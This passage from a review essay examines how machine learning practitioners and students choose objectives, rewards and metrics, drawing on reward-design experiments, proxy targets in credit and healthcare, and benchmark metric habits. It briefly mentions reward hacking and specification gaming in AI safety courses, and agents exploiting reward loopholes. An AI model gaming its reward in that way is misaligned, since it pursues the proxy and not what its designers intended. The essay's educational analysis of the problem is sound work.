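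This resembles the trial and error that Sutton and Barto describe for rewards, except that the engineers check each result against a written list of requirements. Separate constraints also help. No single reward could express the delivery company's goal, but the company could write its safety rule as a constraint.

Engineers have some advantages in this comparison. A badly formulated engineering problem can produce an obviously impossible design, such as a wing with negative thickness, whereas a list of patients ranked by future cost looks normal even when cost is the wrong objective. Engineers also often have a client who has supplied requirements. Still, Martins and Ning teach formulation as an explicit skill in their first chapter, and machine learning textbooks could do the same without new mathematics.

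### Products and fairness

Books about building products with machine learning have to consider what the product is for. Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), a free guide for teams, recommends choosing a single number to rank models so that the team can decide quickly. In one of his examples, one cat detector has 95% precision (the share of its "cat" answers that are right) and 90% recall, and another has 98% and 85%. Ng suggests comparing them by their F1 score, a kind of average of the two measures, which is 92.4% for the first detector and 91.0% for the second.

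That single number includes a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed cat. Among 1,000 pictures of cats, the detector with higher recall finds 50 more cats and produces about 30 more false alarms. If a false alarm is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a missed cat, the other detector is better. Ng tells teams to change a metric that ranks models wrongly. His example is a more accurate cat detector that occasionally lets pornographic images through. The advice is practical, but it relies on somebody noticing that the ranking is wrong.

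Chip Huyen's *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) grew out of a Stanford course and separates a company's objectives from the model's. In one example, a news feed should show people engaging posts without spreading misinformation. A company could train one model on a weighted sum of the two aims, but it would have to retrain the model every time it changed the weights. Huyen recommends training separate models for engagement and quality, then combining their scores in a weighted sum. Like Bishop's separate loss matrix, this keeps the value judgment visible and adjustable. The company still has to choose the weights and find a proxy for quality.

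Christian Kästner's *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), which accompanies his course at Carnegie Mellon, distinguishes the goals of the organisation, its users and the model, and teaches students to define measures for each. Google's free online course on problem framing has learners describe the goal without mentioning machine learning, then choose the model's output and a measure of success. It also teaches that every proxy label has potential problems. But the course is short, and learners mostly read and answer quick questions rather than frame a problem of their own.

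*Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, comes closest to addressing the problem with the patient-ranking algorithm. It treats a mismatch between the target variable and the decision-maker's real goal as a reason to doubt whether an automated decision is legitimate. For example, a police force may want to predict crime, but its data record arrests. Hardt also co-wrote *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, which treats the loss more conventionally. A student could easily read that book in a required machine learning course and never take the elective that uses *Fairness and Machine Learning*.

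### Ethics in the curriculum

In their 2023 guidelines for computer science degrees, three professional bodies, the ACM, IEEE and AAAI, made "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" a separate subject area and recommended teaching it across the curriculum. Universities follow these recommendations unevenly. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) collects several studies of what departments teach. Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues found ethics-related content in only 12% of technical machine learning courses, though their study dates from 2019. Weichert and colleagues found that 33% of 250 computing programmes required a separate ethics course. Barkhuff and Zegura also counted ethics teaching within other courses, and found that 55% of 100 American bachelor's programmes required some.

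None of these figures measures how many students learn to choose an objective. Casey Fiesler and colleagues examined more than 100 syllabi for technology ethics courses and found that they concentrated on law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social effects of AI. A student could pass an exam on these topics without ever choosing a target variable.

Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, examined 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions. Their criteria include whether a course's intended outcomes relate to algorithmic fairness and whether it puts fairness metrics in context. They had GPT-4o-mini score each syllabus in four roles, such as an instructor and a department chair. Because one model played all four roles, its scores are not equivalent to those of four independent reviewers. The sample contains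 only courses on fairness, ethics and related subjects, 18 of them for graduate students, so it can't show what a typical machine learning student learns.

Dougherty argues that a company that uses a classifier to hire people has reduced hiring to classification, and that its choice of loss function determines what this reduction preserves. He proposes that students who do a standard exercise on reducing one problem to another also describe a real use of the reduction and name something it leaves out. This would take no class time, but he has no results from trying it.

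*Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (Yacoby, 2026) describes an elective at Wellesley College for undergraduates with little or no experience of machine learning. The course includes questions about formulating the objective in its regular problem sets, which follow an imaginary hospital in a distant part of the universe. One of its aims is for students to connect metrics to outcomes that matter to people.

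In one lesson, students examine maximum likelihood, the usual justification for squared error. Yaniv Yacoby argues that minimising average error favours the majority. Suppose nine patients in ten need a dose of 10, the tenth needs 20, and their records are identical. Minimising squared error gives everyone a dose of 11, which is 1 too high for the majority and 9 too low for the minority. Students then add a hidden variable to the model and work out whether it solves the problem. The variable can represent the two groups, but if the records don't show which group a patient belongs to, the prediction with the lowest squared error is still 11. The hospital would need better information or a different loss.

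Yacoby surveyed 12 of the 16 students anonymously. All 12 enjoyed the course and felt better prepared to reason about evaluating a machine learning system in its social context. Nine agreed that the ethical material had improved their understanding of the mathematics. One student contrasted the open discussions with an earlier machine learning course, where the ethics exercises were sometimes optional and had a correct answer. These reports of satisfaction and confidence are encouraging, but nobody tested whether the students could choose a better target or loss than before. Yacoby acknowledges that the survey had no control group and didn't follow students over time, and he hopes to run a longer comparison.

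### AI safety courses

AI safety courses treat badly specified objectives as a main subject. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs free online courses. An earlier version of its alignment curriculum gave a week to misspecified rewards and assigned Krakovna and colleagues' essay on specification gaming. The Center for AI Safety's online course, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, covers the same problem under the name "proxy gaming". Boaz Barak's autumn 2025 AI safety course at Harvard included reward hacking and the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave.

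Most of this teaching helps people recognise bad objectives, and far less of it has them write their own. One good exception is an exercise in ARENA, a training programme for people who want to do technical safety work. Learners change the reward in a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, so that the cart "dances". They have to decide what counts as dancing before they can reward it. Berkeley's Pacman exercise doesn't ask learners to define the behaviour they want.

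All these safety courses are optional, so they attract people already interested in the problem. A simple test would be to have participants write a reward for a task before and after the course, and to train an agent on each reward. No organisation that runs these courses seems to have published such a test.

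## How trained people write reward functions

Few courses have students write a reward and then check which behavior it rewards, but researchers have tested trained people on this. In the fullest study, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed practitioners, watched 30 people write rewards for a small task, and trained agents on thousands of rewards to see how much the results depended on the learning algorithm. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) still cites the study as evidence that even experts design rewards by trial and error, though Knox worked on both papers.

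### How practitioners wrote their last reward

The survey covered 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year. They worked at two American universities and in the AI research divisions of two large companies. Twenty-two of them (92%) had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward function. Knox also found trial and error in research on self-driving cars, in all eight papers whose design process he could establish.

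Respondents could give several answers about how they wrote the first version of their reward function. Fifteen used a reward someone else had written, fifteen relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, and only ten specified a performance objective for the task. Adopting an existing reward, as the CoastRunners researchers did, was more common than starting from a definition of success.

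Of the 24 volunteers who responded, 18 judged their rewards by watching the trained agent and 15 by plotting a performance metric. Only two scored example trajectories (records of what an agent did), which can expose a bad reward before anyone trains an agent on it. Seven respondents (29%) had seen their agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it, though the sample is too small to estimate that rate precisely.

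Trial and error isn't a bad method in itself. But without written requirements like those of Martins and Ning's engineers, a designer may stop as soon as the agent's behaviour looks right, even if it looks right only in the situations the designer happened to watch.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

For the experiment, Booth and colleagues used a modified version of Hungry Thirsty, a task that Singh, Lewis and Barto devised in 2009 to study where rewards come from. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. It can eat only when it is at the food and isn't thirsty, and eating satisfies its hunger for just one step. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, but thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. A good agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks, and walks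 back to the food.

The true task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

$$\big[\,r(\text{hungry, thirsty}),\;\; r(\text{hungry, not thirsty}),\;\; r(\text{not hungry, thirsty}),\;\; r(\text{not hungry, not thirsty})\,\big]$$

The reward $[0, 0, 1, 1]$ gives 1 point for each step without hunger, which is the metric itself. All the available learning algorithms could learn from it, so a participant could have written a correct reward by entering the metric from the task description into the four boxes.

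The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Booth and colleagues call them experts. That label is too strong for some of them, but they are a reasonable sample of people recently trained by universities.

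Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They spoke aloud as they worked, and an experimenter took notes. The software plotted the true metric, the return under the participant's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Everyone received $40, with another $10 for the ten people whose final choices produced the best agents on the true metric. The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid. They struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

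To test a submitted reward, the researchers used value iteration, an algorithm that calculates the best policy directly when the environment is small and fully known. They calculated one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor and another from $[0, 0, 1, 1]$, then ran each for 100 episodes. If both policies did equally well on the true metric, the reward was *valid* for that placement of food and water. A reward *encoded the task* if it was valid for all 12 placements. Because value iteration finds very nearly the best policy, the learning algorithm can't explain a reward's failure on this test.

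### What the participants submitted

When food and water were close together, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 were valid, and the other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task. Those failures came from 8 of the 12 participants on the large grid and 8 of the 18 on the small one.

Part of this may be bad luck. The software moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent, and participants tried only about four rewards on average, so some may never have watched an agent in the hardest layout. But the task description made clear that the locations were random, and participants could have worked out on paper the consequences of a long walk.

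Almost all of them (97%) shaped the reward, although the plain metric would have worked. They could only have learned this by trying it, and a full training run with the slower algorithms took between 3 and 9 minutes on the researchers' computer. Shaping can also help in this task. The best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found, for a version without a time limit, was $[-0.05, -0.01, 1.0, 0.5]$, which penalizes hunger slightly less when the agent has had a drink. Booth and colleagues point out that even Sutton and Barto depart from their own advice when they add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their agents.

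Booth and colleagues summarised every statement in the transcripts of participants' spoken reasoning, which gave 990 summaries, and grouped these into broader themes. Most participants (83%) decided how good each state was and set its reward accordingly. One gave −1 to being hungry and thirsty, which they called the worst possible state, and 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they called the best. They then chose "some arbitrary small value" for one of the remaining states. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, or that the result depends on how often the agent visits each state.

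Rating the states one at a time is a natural mistake, because the word "reward" suggests a judgment of what has just happened. But an agent maximises the return, so staying forever in a mildly good state may earn it more than reaching an excellent one if it has to take negative rewards on the way. The software may have encouraged the mistake by asking for one number per state, which looks like a request for ratings. Participants might have thought more about sequences of events if they had written the reward as a program. However, many published rewards are also sums of points for features of the current state, so the format isn't especially artificial.

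### Why one agent would never eat

Participant P25 reasoned this way and submitted $[-1.0, 0.3, -0.35, 1.0]$. The ranking is sensible, with being neither hungry nor thirsty as the best state and being both as the worst. Being hungry but not thirsty seems better than the reverse, because an agent that isn't thirsty can eat when it reaches the food. Yet according to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

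The following arithmetic is an illustration, not their calculation. Suppose the agent starts at the water, the food is nine steps away, and it never gets thirsty while drinking. If it drinks for all 200 steps, it is always hungry but never thirsty, so it earns $200 \times 0.3 = 60$ points.

An agent that sets off for the food has a probability of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ of arriving before it becomes thirsty. If it does arrive in time, it can eat until thirst strikes, which takes ten meals on average. Nine of these leave it neither hungry nor thirsty, and the tenth leaves it thirsty. It then walks back, hungry and thirsty, for nine steps. On average, the whole trip earns

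$$\underbrace{9 \times 0.3}_{\text{walking there}} \;+\; \underbrace{9 \times 1.0 - 0.35}_{\text{eating}} \;-\; \underbrace{9 \times 1.0}_{\text{walking back}} \;=\; 2.35$$

The trip takes 28 steps, and the agent could have earned 8.4 points by drinking for that long. So under P25's reward, even a successful trip scores lower than drinking. The other 61% of trips are worse, because the agent has to turn round without eating. If thirst strikes on the fifth step, for example, the agent loses 4.8 points over ten steps, when it could have earned 3 by drinking.

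The table gives approximate averages for a 200-step episode, assuming the foraging agent turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty and takes one step to drink.

| Distance to food | Policy | Total under P25's reward | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 steps | Drink forever | 60 | 0 |
| 9 steps | Forage | −17 | 45 |
| 3 steps | Drink forever | 60 | 0 |
| 3 steps | Forage | 64 | 106 |

Foraging narrowly wins when the food is three steps away, the shortest distance on the small grid. A designer who had watched an agent only in that layout could reasonably have believed the reward worked.

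Reducing the 0.3 to 0 would not have fixed P25's problem. Drinking forever would then earn nothing, but a successful nine-step trip would earn −0.35, because the walk back still subtracts 9 points. The safe repair is to give both hungry states the same number and both other states the same higher number, as in $[-1, -1, 1, 1]$. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so this reward ranks all policies exactly as $[0, 0, 1, 1]$ does.

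Knowing about reward accumulation didn't always help. Participant 23 correctly warned that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent would "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". But the reward function P23 submitted, $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]$, gives 0.5 points for that state. The function is valid when the food is near and invalid when it is far away.

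### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

In supervised learning, a model *overfits* when it does well on its training data and worse on new data. Booth and colleagues apply the idea to rewards. Let $M(r, D)$ be the average score on the true metric of agents trained on reward $r$, where $D$ is a set of learning algorithms, settings and environments. If a designer has tested rewards only on a small part $D_1$ of the full range $D$, then $r_1$ is overfit if there is another reward $r_2$ for which

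$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \qquad \text{but} \qquad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D)$$

To look for overfitting, the researchers took the participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one was valid at least in the easiest layouts. They trained new agents on every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms, DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted.

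This figure probably overstates the problem. "Clearly" meant a lead of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, or an average of 4 steps out of 200 in each episode. With several earlier rewards and three algorithms to compare, some participants would have failed by chance. When the researchers compared averages over all three algorithms, the share fell to 46% (11 of 24). The participants also had little reason to avoid overfitting, since their bonus depended on how well their reward worked with the algorithm they had chosen.

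Participant 20 tried $[-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 1]$, which gave DDQN agents an average of about 28 steps without hunger per training episode, but submitted $[-5, 15, 5, 100]$, which gave them about 0.2. Divided by 100, the final reward is $[-0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1]$, which is close to the earlier one. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the size of the numbers probably prevented DDQN from learning.

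The researchers also tested overfitting without participants. They gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each one, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and added up the true metric over training. They then repeated this with a different discount factor or *learning rate*, which sets how much the agent changes its estimates after each experience.

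To compare the resulting rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation. Take every possible pair of rewards, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that come in the same order in both rankings and $D$ the number that come in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a value of 0 means knowing one ranking doesn't help predict the other. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in the same order for each result, which is $(1+\tau)/2$.

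| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |

So a reward that beats another at one learning rate is only slightly more likely than not to beat it at the other. For some rewards, performance changed greatly between settings. Agents trained on $[-1, -1, -1, 0.1]$ averaged about 6 steps without hunger per episode with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 with 0.8, and the difference remained when the researchers trained 1,000 more agents in each setting.

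A reward that does well at a discount factor of 0.8 and badly at 0.99 may describe a different task at 0.99. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the task, so comparing results across learning rates gives clearer evidence of overfitting. Random variation between training runs also pushes correlations towards zero, and ten runs per reward won't have removed all of it.

A second test compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written, all of them valid in the easy layouts. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The plain metric, $[0, 0, 1, 1]$, was the best of the 107 for both PPO and A2C, which supports Sutton and Barto's advice to reward only the real goal.

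This means that much of what people learn from designing rewards by trial and error may be about their algorithm and its settings rather than the task. It also makes comparisons between algorithms less trustworthy. If researchers adjust a reward until their own algorithm does well, a rival algorithm may do badly on it without being worse in general. Booth and colleagues therefore suggest defining two rewards, one to state the task and one, treated as a setting of the algorithm, that designers may adjust to help it learn.

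All of these experiments used one small grid world. People who design rewards at work have more than an hour, but they usually lack a true metric that somebody else has written down, which makes their job harder. Two small studies suggest that practitioners also struggle when they aren't writing four numbers from scratch. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty, and without help they picked the better one 65% of the time. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), five practitioners without special help each adjusted the eight weights of a Lunar Lander reward about 50 times, and agents trained on the results landed on the pad in only 20% of attempts.

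### Goals and rewards without training

The experiment had no untrained participants, so it can't show whether training makes people better or worse at writing rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) is the closest thing to a comparison, since most of its participants had no background in AI. It compares rewards with *goals*, lists of facts that should be true when the agent finishes.

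Fifteen people recruited online watched videos of a robot delivering a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery. They tried to specify the behaviour in each video both as a goal and as a reward. For the goal, they selected facts from a list of six or seven. For the reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. A reward counted as correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video.

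Rani and colleagues expected goals to be easier to get right, but only 8 of the 45 goals (18%) were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 rewards (47%). The most common mistake with goals was to include steps in the task as well as its outcome. For example, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end. Including such steps was less of a problem in the table of scores, because a participant could give points for picking up the suitcase and still have a correct reward.

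In one follow-up variation, five people saw new videos that highlighted when a fact stopped being true, and got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In another, 15 other people did only the suitcase task, with scores for facts alone, and got 67% right for both goals and rewards. So confusion about the goals seems to largely explain the advantage of rewards in the main study. A separate group of 15 picked which of three videos matched a given specification, and were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

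Participants nevertheless preferred goals, which 13 of 15 in the main study found easier to specify. Writing a reward took 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for a goal, and participants rated it more mentally demanding (12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4). Of the 21 correct rewards, 16 contained unnecessary scores, which resembles the trained participants' habit of shaping.

The share of trained participants whose rewards encoded Hungry Thirsty was, by coincidence, also 47%, but the two figures measure different things. The untrained group saw the exact behaviour they had to produce, in a single layout with no randomness, while a trained participant's reward had to work in 12 layouts with unpredictable thirst. Agents in the untrained group's tasks also couldn't get stuck in loops, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody could make P25's mistake of rewarding an agent for standing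 still. A fair comparison would require giving Hungry Thirsty to people who had never studied reinforcement learning, which no one seems to have done.

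## How practitioners choose metrics and prediction targets

People who build prediction systems usually start with existing data and look for a column that comes close to what their employer wants. The Hungry Thirsty participants started with empty boxes to fill in, which is rare in practice.

### From "lead quality" to a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows one such search inside a large American e-commerce and media company. The study draws on more than 50 interviews and on the six months that one of the two researchers spent working on the company's data science team in 2017. The project was for a subsidiary, which the study calls CarCorp, that sells car dealers the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or a short credit history. The trade calls these people "leads". CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the leads'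 quality so that dealers would keep buying them.

The business team had several ideas of what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and narrowed this down to whether the dealer could finance the person. Since dealers have different approval rules, the first prediction target was each dealer's decision. CarCorp processed almost two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and dealers had little incentive to do so. The data scientists concluded that they couldn't predict dealers' decisions without more data.

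The teams then turned to credit scores, which strongly influence those decisions. CarCorp had scores for about 10% of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. It could not legally get exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, so it relied on ranges from other companies, which set the boundaries differently. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile the ranges, business analysts proposed predicting only whether a score was above 500. Market analysis, and to some extent word of mouth, suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. This became the target, which removed much of the work of reconciling the ranges.

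Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies, in which credit score stands in for dealer decisions, dealer decisions for financeability, and financeability for quality. Each substitution is plausible, but errors accumulate along the chain. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the credit score would have a correlation of only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ with quality, even before anyone reduced the score to two categories.

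The model still failed. Many leads had credit scores of 476–525, a range that straddles the threshold, and at best the model separated them slightly better than a coin toss. Adding free tax data didn't help, and the team couldn't find out whether a credit bureau's richer data would help without buying it, which they decided not to do. Two months later, the company halted the project. A business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of low credit score from another, a task that had not been part of the original aim.

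Missing data, the price of data, the law and convenience influenced the choice of target. The team did not explicitly debate the ethics, although the two targets would have treated people differently. With the first, CarCorp would have sent most people to the dealer most likely to accept them. With the second, people with credit scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even if some dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the first was fairer, because a model trained on dealers' past decisions would also copy their prejudices. Their account covers one project at one company, though they saw similar dynamics in other projects there.

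### A more accurate prediction of the wrong thing

CarCorp's target failed visibly because the model couldn't predict it. In the patient-ranking algorithm, medical costs were a poor target even though a model could predict them well. Obermeyer and colleagues' retraining experiment used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital, and it included a third target, avoidable costs. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

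| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is the best at finding what its developers trained it to find. A developer who chose total costs as the target and compared the models by how well they found expensive patients would therefore have kept the total-cost model, which selected the fewest Black patients.

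Improving the model wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Let $C$ be what a patient's care actually costs, $H$ what it would cost if the patient received all the care they needed, and $f$ the model's prediction. Then

$$f - H = (f - C) + (C - H)$$

Training and testing measure only the first bracket. A better model shrinks it towards zero but doesn't change the second. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care, but the second faces barriers and receives only $7,000 of it. A crude model that can't tell them apart might predict $8,500 for both. Each prediction is off by $1,500, but the patients correctly get the same rank. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives $10,000 and $7,000, so here greater accuracy creates the unfairness by ranking the second patient well below the first despite their equal need.

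Testing on new patients doesn't reveal the error, because their records contain costs too. As Passi and Barocas point out about arrest records, a test can't detect an error that the training and test data share.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to test whether a proposed target also predicts related outcomes. Cost would probably have passed a loose version of this test. The patients ranked highest by the cost model even accounted for slightly more avoidable costs than those ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model. The fault became obvious only when the researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score, so someone had to choose both the second outcome and the groups to compare.

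Doctors' judgment corrected little of the error. The hospital prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile of risk, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of risk scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

Changing the prediction target reduced the disparity much more. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

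### What gives way when a target is hard to predict

*FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a tool for comparing definitions of a target, suggests that technical developers may take the target as given and concentrate on matters such as data quality and accuracy, but it does not measure how often this happens. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, and found that they did question their targets and often changed them. However, the researchers recruited them through their own professional networks and required some training or experience in the field, so they may be more thoughtful about targets than most.

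The interviewees weighed a target's *validity*, or whether it measured the intended concept, against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it would cost, and whether other institutions could use it. They were stricter about prediction than about validity. Several had firm cutoffs for predictive performance, and one used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. (The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.) They tolerated imperfect validity, especially when the stakes seemed low. Guerdan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that predictive performance can be summarized in a single number, while establishing validity requires several kinds of evidence.

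When the standard for predictive performance is fixed and the standard for a worthwhile target is flexible, practitioners tend to compromise on the target. A researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with a cardiovascular condition, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. The new target was easier partly because the model's inputs included closely related kidney measurements, so it wasn't clear that the model had learned anything useful. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have been more careful with a model for use in a clinic.

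Interviewees also borrowed targets and metrics from earlier projects. One proposed predicting whether university applicants would achieve a grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had used that target. Another, who led a team that built software to grade essays from 1 to 6, adopted the field's most prominent metric, quadratic weighted kappa. It measures agreement with human graders, adjusted for chance, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The resulting model almost never gave a 6, and some students submitted the same essay dozens of times to try to get one.

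The squared penalty can explain this. Suppose an essay has a 50% chance of deserving a 6, a 30% chance of deserving a 5 and a 20% chance of deserving a 4. The expected squared error is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.1$ for a grade of 6 and $0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.7$ for a grade of 5. The model does better by giving a 5, although 6 is the most likely grade. The team eventually switched to a metric that balanced accuracy against leaving students some chance of a perfect score.

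In one case, a team put validity ahead of accuracy. A data scientist was developing a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and an early version predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. Anyone who checked the model's accuracy without asking where the test results came from would have missed this problem. The team couldn't find a way to fix it, so they abandoned the project.

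### One metric at a time

Most of the evidence on metrics comes from counting the metrics reported in published research. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examined results from 3,867 papers on 2,298 benchmark datasets in the public database Papers with Code. For 77.2% of the datasets, the database listed only one metric. Accuracy was the most common metric, and it was the only one listed for 83.1% of the datasets where it appeared. The database may omit some secondary metrics that the papers reported, so these percentages could be too high.

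One detail is especially revealing. The F1 score, which Ng recommended for comparing cat detectors, is a special case of a metric with an adjustable setting, $\beta$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives them equal weight, while lower values favour precision and higher values favour recall. The choice can change which model scores higher. Ng's first detector does with $\beta = 1$, but his second does with $\beta = 0.5$, by 95.1% to 94.0%. The F1 score, which sets $\beta$ to 1, was among the most widely used metrics in the database, and Blagec and colleagues found a different value of $\beta$ only once. It's hard to believe that false alarms and missed cases were equally bad in nearly all of those applications.

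Machine translation has an even stronger convention. Its standard metric, BLEU, measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers from leading conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used BLEU alone, with no other metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, that second share was 82.1%. Over the decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics as improvements on BLEU, but 89% of these never appeared in another translation paper at the same conferences. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) found BLEU in 341 of 345 recent papers, although "BLEU" was one of the search terms used to find them.

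Relying on BLEU can change which translation system is judged best. In a 2020 competition to translate Japanese into English, NiuTrans led by 1.1 BLEU points, a margin that most papers would treat as clear evidence of a better system. Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored very slightly higher on a rival metric that compares characters, and human judges also ranked it first.

### Habit and reason in medical imaging

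These counts can't show whether researchers chose a metric out of habit or for a reason, because someone who thought carefully about BLEU and someone who copied it from the last paper both report BLEU. A practitioner chooses a metric for a reason if some fact about the problem supports the choice and a different fact would have led to a different choice. Finding this out requires asking practitioners why they chose their metrics.

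*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from organisers of biomedical image analysis competitions. In 24% of the 138 competitions, held between 2018 and 2022, the organisers had based their metrics on common practice. The organisers of the other 76% did not necessarily choose well, since their reasons could have been mistaken. In three competitions, the organisers had unknowingly ranked entrants by two versions of the same metric.

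Practitioners can also spread errors out of habit. In 2018, a well-known competition on finding cells in images introduced a metric under the name "mean average precision", which already referred to a different metric. Precision doesn't count missed cells, but the competition's formula included them in the denominator. A program with 80 correct detections, 20 false ones and 20 missed cells has a precision of 80%, but scores 67% by the competition's formula. Influential later papers copied the name.

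The most popular metric in the field, the Dice coefficient, shows why the reason matters. It measures the overlap between the area $A$ that a program marks and the true area $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Suppose a scan contains one tumour of 1,000 pixels and two of 10 pixels each. One program marks the large tumour perfectly but misses both small ones, which gives a Dice coefficient of 0.99. Another marks both small tumours perfectly but only 850 pixels of the large one, which gives 0.92. The first program is better for a surgeon who needs the outline of the large tumour. But a doctor who wants to know whether the cancer has spread needs the small tumours found too, and missing both lowers the Dice coefficient by only 0.01.

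*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) tried to replace habit with a procedure for choosing metrics. A group of 73 experts worked towards agreement on it through five workshops and nine surveys. The user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of facts such as whether exact boundaries matter, whether the structures are small, and whether some mistakes are worse than others. A flowchart then uses these facts to select a set of metrics. For the doctor above, it would recommend counting how many tumours the program found. Where some mistakes are worse than others, it generally recommends expected cost, which applies a table of penalties like Bishop's loss matrix. Bishop's textbook had taught the idea since 2006, but the experts noted that this metric was not well known in their field.

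The experts also advise against choosing a metric just because it matches the training loss. The needs of the application should determine the metric, which can then guide the choice of loss. Because one metric rarely covers everything that matters, they generally recommend several that measure different things.
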